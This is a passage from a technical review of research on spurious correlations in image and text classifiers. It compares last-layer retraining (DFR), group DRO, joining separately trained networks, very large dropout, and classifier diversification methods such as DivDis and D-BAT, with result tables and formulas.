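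None of this yet separates ERM from pretraining. For that, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated DFR with the ResNet-50 in three conditions:

| Source of the representation | Waterbirds, worst group after DFR | CelebA, worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ERM on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Both | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features came from pretraining. The training set is too small for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch, so without pretraining DFR had few useful features to draw on. CelebA has over thirty times as many images, and ERM learned hair colour well enough there without pretraining. The claim that ERM learns the core feature therefore rests mainly on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is better evidence that a pretrained network already has the features and ordinary training fails to use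 them.

Retraining the last layer alone also seems to be enough, at least with so little balanced data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers from scratch instead, accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 90.7%, and when they retrained every layer, it dropped to 35.6%. Fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network on the balanced set, without the ERM stage, gave 89.3%.

### Joined images and complete correlation

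The harder cases for this view come from the joined images, which later papers call Dominoes. In the version Kirichenko and colleagues used, the top half showed a zero or a one, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed another digit, clothing or a vehicle, which determined the label.

Blacking out the top half of the image can be a misleading test of whether such a network has learned the lower half, because the network may classify a blank top half as a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero. They avoided this problem by fitting a new linear classifier to the representation. That classifier failed only on the vehicles, and only under complete correlation.

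Success in this test may be weaker evidence than it seems, because features learned for one purpose are often useful for another. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, so that it could not learn about the lower half, and then fitted the linear classifier to its representation in the same way. The classifier identified the lower half with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles.

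The results under complete correlation look weaker against this baseline. For digits, the network trained on both halves reached 99%, so it had learned something about the neglected half. For clothing and vehicles, it did about as well as the baseline network, which was trained only on zeros and ones. Its high accuracy on clothing therefore doesn't show that it had learned about clothing. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the networks beat the baseline on all three.

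Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that one can recover the core feature if the correlation is incomplete or if the gap in complexity is smaller than that between digits and vehicles. The first condition is well supported, but the second rests on fewer cases than it appears to. One further case for it is a version of MNIST in which colour is the shortcut and the label is one of five pairs of digits. Under complete correlation, a small convolutional network scored 0% on its worst group, and DFR raised this to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%, so part of the core feature was still missing or hard to extract.

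### When a network learns both features

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examines why a handful of counterexamples should make such a difference, using a setting simple enough to analyse. Inputs are lists of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. In the main example, the core feature is the product of ten of these values and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of four others and agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. A product of more values is harder to learn, so the experimenter can set the complexity of each feature exactly. The network has two layers and 100 hidden units, and it trains on fresh examples at every step.

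At the start of training, the strength of the learning signal for the inputs behind the spurious and the core feature is, respectively,

$$\left(\lambda-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right|$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the numbers of values in each product, and $\xi_k$ shrinks roughly like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. With $s = 4$ and $c = 10$, the signal for the core feature is weaker by a factor of the order of $n^3$. Its perfect accuracy barely helps. The strength of the correlation enters only as a multiplier, so unless $\lambda$ is very close to one half, the network learns the shortcut first.

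What happens next depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose that one part of the network has learned to use the shortcut as well as possible, and that the rest still contributes nothing. The network then gives the correct label a probability of $\lambda$ when the shortcut holds and $1-\lambda$ when it fails. With the usual logistic loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. That is $1-\lambda$ on a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and $\lambda$ on a share $1-\lambda$ of them, or $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ on average. If there were no shortcut, the untrained network would give the wrong label a probability of one half. The ratio of the two is

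$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

and this is how much the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. At 90% correlation the core feature gets 36% of its normal signal. At 95%, the figure for Waterbirds, it gets 19%, and at 99% it gets 4%. Under complete correlation it gets nothing, which fits the Dominoes results.

In the experiments, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%, but it had an unlimited supply of new examples. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning lowered accuracy when the dataset was limited. A shortcut almost as complex as the core feature still slowed the network's learning.

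Qiu and colleagues also found that the hidden units split into two sets, one for each feature, with almost no overlap. Such a split is harder to see in image networks, so they fitted one last layer to predict the shortcut and another to predict the core feature. Very few units had a large weight in both. This would explain why DFR works, since a new last layer can reduce the weights on the shortcut units without changing the others. When they retrained the last layer, the weights shifted this way. The improvement was largest early in training, when the network had partly learned the core feature but still relied mostly on the shortcut.

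Longer training does not remove the shortcut when the correlation is strong. The shortcut units kept their weights even after the network had learned the core feature, and they faded only when the correlation was around 60%. In the theoretical analysis, these units also stop responding to the core feature, so in a small network they could take up capacity that the core feature needs, and DFR would not help in that case.

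The order of learning isn't always so neat. Qiu and colleagues tried a second type of function, in which simple parts help the network learn more complex ones, and it learned both features at the same time. This is bad news for methods such as Just Train Twice, which treat the mistakes of a briefly trained network as a guide to the minority groups. On these data, the overlap between the examples that such methods picked out and the true minority stayed below one half (as the number of shared examples divided by the number in either set). DFR has no such problem because someone has labelled the groups. (It may need less labelling than that. Retraining on the unbalanced training data with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty also helped, and Hill and colleagues take up the question of why retraining can work on unbalanced held-out data.)

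All this assumes that the two features depend on entirely separate inputs, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. A bird and its background nearly meet this condition. Hair colour and gender in a photograph of a face probably don't, yet DFR works well on CelebA, so complete separation may not be necessary.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Waterbirds and Dominoes contain shortcuts that their designers added deliberately. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR on two shortcuts that networks learn from ordinary ImageNet training.

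The background experiments used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes, and a version of it that places each object on a randomly chosen background. They kept the representation of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and retrained only the last layer. A last layer fitted on the original images scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on objects with random backgrounds. One fitted on the random-background images did considerably better on random backgrounds, and also on backgrounds cut from paintings, which were not in its training data. Its accuracy on ordinary images was slightly lower, because the background helps to classify those images.

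The new last layer reduced the model's reliance on backgrounds but did not eliminate it. Swapping the background left the prediction unchanged in 92.4% of cases, up from 87.5% with the original last layer. On images with a random background, the share of predictions that matched the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

Reliance on texture was harder to correct. ImageNet networks tend to classify an image by its surface texture, whereas people go by shape. Researchers measure this with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, and the shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. Stylized ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which a style-transfer program has removed the original textures, so a classifier trained on it has to use shape. The table compares training a new last layer on the ordinary ResNet-50 with training the whole network from scratch on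 the same images.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| New last layer, stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| New last layer, both sets | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Trained from scratch, stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Trained from scratch, both sets | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

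Training from scratch on stylized images raised the shape bias by 60 points, while training only a new last layer raised it by less than 13. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because the last layer was trained on 1.2 million stylized images. More likely, ordinary ImageNet training had not produced the shape features that a network learns when texture doesn't help. When both methods train on ordinary and stylized images together, the gap in shape bias nearly closes, but training from scratch still scores five points higher on corrupted images.

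More pretraining made little difference. For a base-size vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fitting a new last layer on both sets raised the shape bias from 36% to 39.9%. The shape-bias results are the clearest limit on Kirichenko and colleagues' view in their own paper, and they concede that anyone who wants the highest shape bias should train the whole network.

### Whether robust training improves the representation

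If the last layer is usually at fault, methods such as group DRO, which train the whole network to resist the shortcut, may also owe their success to a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks by different methods, replaced each network's last layer using DFR, and compared the results. Any remaining difference should come from the representation.

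One of their datasets, FMOW, has satellite images in 62 classes of building and land use, and its groups are regions of the world. They used the merged version of CivilComments. The networks are again a ResNet-50 and BERT, and the group DRO figures come from training with early stopping.

| Worst group | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
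| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Before DFR, group DRO beats ERM by up to 47 points. After DFR, neither group DRO nor two simpler methods that give more weight to small groups or classes beats ERM by more than one or two points. DFR also fails to improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the held-out images are more recent than the training images and so also help the network adjust to change over time. Group DRO apparently learns a nearly optimal last layer but barely improves the features beneath it.

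Weight decay, a penalty on large weights throughout the network, shows the same pattern. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings before DFR and the highest after. Judging the representations by worst-group accuracy before DFR would therefore have given the wrong ranking.

The choice of network and its pretraining did matter. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on FMOW. On all three datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with the network's ordinary average accuracy. This relationship did not hold on chest X-rays, where DFR often made little difference. The best results came from ConvNext, a family of convolutional networks introduced in 2022. ConvNext Large, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. ConvNext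 Small reached 50.6% on FMOW, where the best published result was 47.6%, although the other methods had not fitted anything to the held-out images.

Even before DFR, ConvNext Large scored 88.9% on Waterbirds, very close to the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues obtained with a transformer. The transformer architecture therefore probably doesn't explain their result.

Izmailov and colleagues compared different ways of pretraining the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Pretraining with labels gave the best results after DFR, and three methods that don't use labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) came close. Starting from random weights was far worse on Waterbirds and FMOW and somewhat worse on CelebA, in line with what Kirichenko and colleagues had found. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 45.4% after DFR when it started from random weights, 72.0% with multilingual pretraining and 73.8% with English pretraining.

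DFR also helped less with better language models. The table gives worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for BERT and DeBERTa, a later, stronger model of the same general kind. The first column is for DFR on the pretrained representation without fine-tuning, and the other two are for the fine-tuned network.

| | DFR, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned by ERM | Fine-tuned, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
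| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

DeBERTa-Base without DFR beats BERT-Large with it. Changing the pretrained model therefore helped more than retraining the last layer, which supports the previous section's view at least as much as this one's. But pretraining alone was not enough. BERT's 37.4% before fine-tuning is hardly better than guessing among three classes, so a linear classifier could not use the core feature until the model had been fine-tuned on the task with ERM.

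On Waterbirds, by contrast, a ConvNext Large that had never trained on the dataset scored 94.0% after DFR, and training on it added 0.3 points. The larger ImageNet collection has classes for many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. Their warning applies to much of this literature, including the most quoted result for DFR.

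This comparison is limited evidence against feature diversification. The robust methods in it all change how much each example, class or group counts in the loss, and none is designed to make a network learn additional features. Izmailov and colleagues note this, and list ensembles, DivDis and Rich Feature Construction (a way of building rich representations) among the methods they would like to see tested. DFR also doesn't always find the best linear classifier. And when a network still gets half of the images from the worst region wrong, as the best one did on FMOW, DFR cannot show whether another training run would have found features that this one missed.

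## The view that a single training run leaves out useful features

DFR can only reweight the features that a training run has produced, and Zhang and Bottou argue that one run produces fewer than it could. On their account, gradient descent drops features that don't lower the training loss any further, even if they would help on another task or under other conditions. They attribute this to how training works, so a larger network or dataset would not by itself solve the problem. They call their conclusion "sobering" at a time when many organisations are spending heavily on foundation models.

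In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) consider a case that ought to favour pretraining, where the pretraining data are a mixture of many tasks that includes the task of interest. They argue that even then, a classifier built on the pretrained representation may not do as well as a network trained directly on plenty of data from that task. If they are right, the representation can lack a feature the task needs even when pretraining covered the task.

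### Why training drops redundant features

Zhang and Bottou judge a representation by how well a linear classifier can do with it. For a set of features $\Phi$ and a distribution of examples $P$, the lowest achievable cost is

$$C^*_P(\Phi) = \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell\left(w^\top \Phi(x), y\right)\right]$$

Adding features can never raise this cost, because the classifier can give them zero weight. If adding $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$ lowers the cost, then $\Phi_1$ contains information that $\Phi_2$ lacks. If adding either set to the other doesn't lower the cost, the two carry equivalent information. "Information" here means what a linear classifier can use. The raw pixels of a photograph contain everything the photograph shows, but a linear classifier can do little with them.

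If two training runs both reach the lowest possible loss on $P$, joining their features cannot lower it further, so the two representations carry equivalent information. But this holds only for $P$. One network might recognise a bird by its beak and another by the colour of its feathers. If both are equally good on colour photographs, joining their features doesn't help there, but only the first network will still work on pencil drawings.

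Once a network can recognise birds by their beaks, learning feather colour does little more to reduce its training loss, so it may never learn that feature. Regularization can then remove features that look redundant. Zhang and Bottou illustrate this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and then linearly probed on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Weight decay raised the network's CIFAR-10 score from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered its CIFAR-100 score from 49.7% to 29.2%.

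In the opposite direction, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy by only about three points (75.9% against 78.9%), probably because telling a hundred classes apart already requires most of the features that ten classes need. Defenders of pretraining could therefore argue that training on a broader task preserves more features.

Another experiment indicates that a network learns features during a single run and later loses them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a ResNet-18 during one run with a large step size and joined their representations. On classification tasks with one or five examples per class, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot.

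### A four-point counterexample

Yang and colleagues show how pretraining on a mixture of tasks can fail on some of those tasks. In their example, the feature extractor can compute only two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and inputs take only four pairs of values. The points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are positive examples, and $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ are negative. Four tasks use these points in different proportions. The last row of the table gives the mixture of these tasks with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05.

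| | $(1,0)$, positive | $(-1,0)$, positive | $(0,1)$, negative | $(0,-1)$, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Task 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Task 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The entry for $(1,0)$ in the mixture, for example, is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.275$.

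Each task contains only three of the points, and a straight line can separate its positives from its negatives. A network trained directly on any one task can therefore reach 100% accuracy.

No straight line can separate the positive points from the negative ones, because the origin lies halfway between the two positives and also halfway between the two negatives. A linear classifier has to get at least one point wrong, and it makes the fewest errors by misclassifying the point with the least weight, $(0,-1)$. The rule "positive if $\varphi_2 < 0.5$" does this and is right 80% of the time. It doesn't use $\varphi_1$, so Yang and colleagues argue that a network biased towards few features will learn only $\varphi_2$.

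That representation has a single feature, so the linear probe fitted for each task is just a cut-off on $\varphi_2$. In task 3, the positives have $\varphi_2 = 0$ and the negatives have $\varphi_2 = 1$, so a cut-off at 0.5 is always right. A cut-off at −0.5 solves task 4. In tasks 1 and 2, the positives again have $\varphi_2 = 0$, but there are negatives on both sides, at 1 and −1. A single cut-off can exclude only one of these groups, so accuracy is at most 75%.

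The result is odd because the network does worse on tasks 1 and 2, which make up 70% of the pretraining mixture, than on task 4, which makes up 5% and is solved perfectly. The outcome also depends on a small difference in mass. If $(-1,0)$ had carried slightly less mass than $(0,-1)$, the network would have kept $\varphi_1$ and done worse on tasks 3 and 4 instead.

### Joining separately trained networks

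If different runs drop different features, combining the features from several runs should recover some of the dropped ones. Zhang and Bottou tested this with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from different random seeds. They fitted linear probes on new datasets, including iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.

| Pretrained network (parameters) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
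|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 (23.5M) | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% | 90.57% |
| One, twice as wide (94M) | 77.58% | 37.34% | 72.65% | 90.86% |
| One, four times as wide (375M) | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% | 92.13% |
| Four, trained as a single network (94M) | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% | 90.61% |
| Four, trained separately (94M) | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% | 93.09% |

The four separate networks outperform the single network of equal size by 0.6 points on ImageNet, where the theory predicts little difference, and by 9.2 points on iNaturalist, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on CIFAR-10. Ten joined networks reach 49.65% on iNaturalist.

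The network in the fourth row has the same structure as the one in the fifth, but a single run trained all four parts together. Only one part learned features that work well alone, since linear classifiers fitted to each part separately scored 74.3%, 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4% on the ImageNet training images. Adding three weak parts to a ResNet-50 still raised the iNaturalist score by four points, so some of the gain from joining doesn't come from well-trained features. Giving the linear classifier more inputs doesn't fully explain the gain either, because the widest single network supplies as many and scores 38.71%.

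Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a fixed training budget. They compared one ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps with several trained for 400,000 steps in total.

| Networks joined | Steps each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% | 91.2% |
| Four | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% |
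| Five | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% | 92.8% |

The abstract reports a 9% improvement in transfer accuracy with no extra pretraining compute. This corresponds to the 9.2 points that four joined networks gain on iNaturalist, coincidentally the same gain as in the equal-size comparison. The gains on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are 5.8 and 2.3 points. Only pretraining avoids extra compute, because four joined networks have four times the parameters of one and take about four times as much compute to run. The comparison also doesn't include a single network stopped after 100,000 steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from joining networks and how much from stopping early, before training has discarded as many features.

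These figures are all for linear probes, and the advantage mostly disappears under full fine-tuning. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned all the weights on iNaturalist, the single network of double width rose from 37.34% to 66.72%, while the four joined networks reached 64.54%. Zhang and Bottou respond that fine-tuning the joined networks together is a single run, which again discards redundant features. They propose fine-tuning each network separately, freezing them, and then fitting one linear classifier on the joined representations. This two-stage method reached 68.42% on iNaturalist and 88.00% on CIFAR-100, where the wide network reached 87.13%.

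The explanation is plausible, but the size of the wide network's improvement suggests that full fine-tuning also added much of what its representation had lacked. With enough data for the new task, a network may learn missing features during fine-tuning, and the benefit of richer pretraining falls from nine points to less than two.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Zhang and Bottou joined two vision transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, and the pair beat single transformers in linear probing and, with the two-stage method, in fine-tuning. They also joined networks from SEER, a family of image models pretrained on a billion unlabeled Instagram pictures. The joined SEER networks did better in linear probing, but after two-stage fine-tuning they only matched single networks of equal size. The largest combination, with 2.3 billion parameters, scored 85.5% on ImageNet,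 compared with 85.8% for a single network with 10 billion. The SEER networks also differed in size, so their variety did not come from the random seed alone.

Searching for additional features deliberately can work better than training networks from different random seeds. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital left out of the training data. A DenseNet-121 trained normally averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about ten points across runs. Joining twenty networks trained from different seeds raised the average to 76.5% and nearly eliminated the variation. Bonsai, the algorithm behind Rich Feature Construction, reached 78.2% with two rounds of feature discovery. It reweights the training examples so that features from earlier rounds no longer help, which forces the next network to find others.

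### How far the counterexample carries over

The counterexample assumes that the network keeps only one feature. Yang and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research on gradient descent's bias towards sparse solutions, but a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for both features. Whether training favors dropping $\varphi_1$ depends on the loss. The argument above is based on the number of errors, and by that measure $\varphi_1$ is useless once the classifier has $\varphi_2$. Networks usually minimize a loss closer to the logistic loss. On this mixture, the linear classifier with the lowest logistic loss uses both features, with weights of about 0.20 on $\varphi_1$ and −0.41 on $\varphi_2$, because the two positive points have unequal mass.

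This fits Yang and colleagues' own proof that a feature correlated with the label in one task will also correlate with the label in almost any mixture that includes the task. They use the result to show that correlation alone does not guarantee that a network will learn a feature. But it also means that most features have some use in the mixture, so their argument depends mostly on the assumption that the network drops them.

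They also assume that some training error remains after pretraining, which is realistic for models that predict text, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. They need this assumption because they think a network that made no errors on the whole mixture would have learned every feature. However, zero error guarantees only that the features are sufficient for the tasks in the mixture. For example, the networks in Shah's experiment fitted images of digits joined to images of vehicles without using the vehicles.

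The assumption about fine-tuning is harder to assess. Yang and colleagues treat it as a kind of linear probing, on the grounds that the weights $w$ end up close to their pretrained values $w^0$. The output is then approximately

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w^0) + \sum_j \left(w_j - w^0_j\right) \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}(x; w^0)$$

The derivatives act as fixed features, and fine-tuning chooses only their coefficients. But there is one such feature for every weight in the network, or 23.5 million for a ResNet-50. A property that a linear classifier can't extract from the 2,048 numbers of the last layer might still be available among these features. Yang and colleagues think points arranged like those in the counterexample could realistically occur in this larger space too, but they don't demonstrate it.

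If fine-tuning can go beyond the linear approximation, the counterexample fails altogether. In all four tasks, the positives have $\varphi_2 = 0$ and the negatives have $\varphi_2 = 1$ or $-1$, so a network that learned to compute $|\varphi_2|$ would get every example right. The pretrained features therefore still contain the information needed for the tasks, even without $\varphi_1$.

The counterexample shows that including a task in the pretraining data doesn't guarantee a representation that a linear probe can use for it. Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that scale alone cannot solve the problem for foundation models. The largest model in their own experiments is ResNet-50, and the rest of their support comes from earlier work, including genomic models that perform worse than small supervised networks and the gap that DFR leaves on joined images. They describe their results as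 an early step and joined representations as an incomplete solution.

### Very large dropout

Training and running several networks is expensive. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, propose a cheaper method that needs only one pretrained network. Dropout is a standard technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero at each training step. They apply it to the representation $\Phi(x)$ during full fine-tuning:

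$$\Phi_{\text{dropout}}(x) = \frac{m(\lambda)}{1-\lambda} \odot \Phi(x)$$

Each entry of $m(\lambda)$ is 0 with probability $\lambda$ and 1 otherwise, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and dividing by $1-\lambda$ keeps the average unchanged. The rate is unusually high, at $\lambda = 0.9$, so only about 205 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers remain at each step, each multiplied by ten. A feature that adds nothing when all the others are present can help when nine tenths of them are missing, so using it can now lower the training loss.

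Zhang and Bottou tested this on four image datasets of about 10,000 to 25,000 pictures each. Each dataset has four parts with the same classes but different kinds of picture, such as sketches and photographs. They fine-tuned on three parts, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test part. For a ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 72.0% across the datasets, the best ensemble 72.9% and very large dropout 74.0%. For a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, the figures were 70.5%, 70.5% and 71.4%. Dropout improved the ResNet-50 on every dataset and the transformer on all but one. Adding an ensemble on top of dropout raised the ResNet-50 only to 74.6%.

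The ensembles here are weaker competitors than the joined networks in the earlier experiments because every member started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning could make members use the pretrained features differently, but it could not add features from another pretraining run.

The method does not work without pretraining. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one of the datasets, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy. They take this to mean that high dropout makes it hard to create new features but not to use existing ones. They also compared two networks pretrained on the same ImageNet pictures, one with a simple recipe and the other with many kinds of data augmentation, which they expect to produce a richer representation.

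| Pretraining recipe | Ordinary fine-tuning | Very large dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Heavy augmentation | 72.0% | 74.0% |

Dropout improved the network with better pretraining more than it improved the simpler one. But even with ordinary fine-tuning, the better pretrained network beat the simpler one with dropout, so starting from a better pretrained model helped more than improving how a weak one was fine-tuned.

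In this work, Zhang and Bottou concede quite a lot to the defenders of pretraining. They now maintain that fine-tuning exploits features a pretrained network already has, some of them in its hidden layers, and that large foundation models make a sufficiently rich representation relatively easy to obtain. This doesn't contradict their earlier claim, because a network can have more features than ordinary fine-tuning uses and still lack some that another training run would have found. But it moves the emphasis from missing features to unused ones, so diversification becomes a change to the fine-tuning step.

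The datasets test changes in style and surroundings, and Zhang and Bottou report average accuracy on the unseen part rather than worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much the method would help on a dataset like Waterbirds. Dropout tends to spread the classifier's weight over many features, but these still include the shortcut.

### Forcing each new network to differ

Changing the random seed can't help when every run learns the same shortcut, as happened with Shah's images that joined digits and vehicles. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Yunis tried to solve this by training networks one after another and preventing each from reusing the main features of earlier networks.

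The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each responding to one direction in the input, in order of strength. After training a network, Yunis takes the top three directions of each weight matrix, with the exception of the last layer, as its main features. The next network starts from new random weights, and every gradient step removes the directions collected so far:

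$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W \left(I - VV^\top\right)$$

Here the columns of $V$ are the collected directions. The procedure needs no group labels and no examples from the test distribution.

For the joined images, Yunis used a small four-layer network and up to 50 rounds. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Swapping the digits between the classes produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles raised the error above 60%, so these networks relied on them. A linear classifier fitted to the middle layers to tell cars from trucks improved only from 65.1% for early networks to 69.3% for late ones, with a spread of 3.9 points. The late networks were also worse at the original task, because the method gets networks to use the vehicles by gradually blocking the digits.

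The method failed when Yunis moved to a ResNet-18, pretrained on 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and linearly probed on CIFAR-100. Ten networks trained with the method scored 30.4%, hardly better than the 29.8% from ten that differed only in their random seed. A single network four times as wide scored 25.1%. Yunis suspects that the networks had learned the same features with their weights rearranged, which would satisfy the method's ban on earlier directions.

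Yunis therefore penalized similarity between the representations directly. If $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' centred representations of the same examples, with one row per example, the measure is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The measure is high when both networks treat the same pairs of examples as similar, and reordering the features does not change it. (The thesis prints the transposes the other way round, which would make the order matter.) Each new network minimized its ordinary loss plus this similarity to a randomly chosen earlier network. The joined representations then scored 35.7%, almost six points more than random seeds achieved. This is good evidence that deliberate diversification can beat chance, but only for a small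 network that had seen about 1% of ImageNet.

The approach did not carry over to language models. Yunis trained eight-layer transformers on a collection of simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, averaging the predictions of six models. The six together did better on Wikipedia than one model three times as wide, although they did slightly worse on the stories. But no method of diversifying the six models clearly beat using random seeds. Their cross-entropy (lower is better) was 7.68 with random seeds, 7.69 with the similarity penalty, and 7.65 at best with methods that gave more weight to words an earlier model had predicted poorly. The uncertainty was about 0.02 for most of these figures.

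Yunis concludes that the language models learned to represent text differently but made much the same predictions. The similarity penalty made their representations less similar, but the gradients of their ordinary loss remained as similar as before. The models also predicted Wikipedia text very poorly. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing among more than 2,000 equally likely words or word pieces. Comparing models this weak provides little evidence about whether diversification would help a large language model.

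## The view that diverse classifiers should be trained on pretrained features

Yunis tried to get each new network to learn features that the earlier ones lacked. Other researchers rely mostly on pretraining for the features and diversify the classifiers that use them. If a pretrained network already represents both the bird and the background, a diversification method can produce one classifier that relies on the bird and another that relies on the background, and a few labels from the new conditions are enough to choose between them. On this view, pretraining and diversification serve different purposes, so better pretraining makes diversification more useful.

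### Agreeing on the training data and differing elsewhere

DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, works this way. In their running example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. An unlabelled photograph of a cow in the desert distinguishes the two possible classifiers, because the one that uses the animal predicts "cow" and the one that uses the background predicts "camel". The method therefore needs unlabelled examples that combine the features differently from the training set, but nobody has to specify the features. D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Agree to Disagree*, uses unlabelled data in the same way.

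Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write both methods as one objective for $K$ classifiers:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A(f_i, f_j)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss of each classifier. $A$ is a penalty on each pair of classifiers, computed from their predictions on the unlabelled examples, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

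In DivDis the penalty is the mutual information between the two sets of predictions:

$$A_{\text{DivDis}} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\, \log \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\, p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the estimated share of unlabelled examples to which classifier $i$ gives label $a$ and classifier $j$ gives label $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each classifier separately. The penalty is zero when the predictions are independent. With two classes, it is equally high for classifiers that always agree and classifiers that always disagree, because in both cases one prediction determines the other. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty because a classifier and its exact opposite use the same feature. A classifier could also avoid the penalty by giving every unlabelled example the same label, so DivDis has a second term that keeps the mix of predicted labels close to an expected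 one.

D-BAT penalizes agreement directly. For two classes, with $p_i(y)$ now the probability that classifier $i$ gives to label $y$ on one unlabelled example, the penalty is the average of

$$A_{\text{D-BAT}} = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

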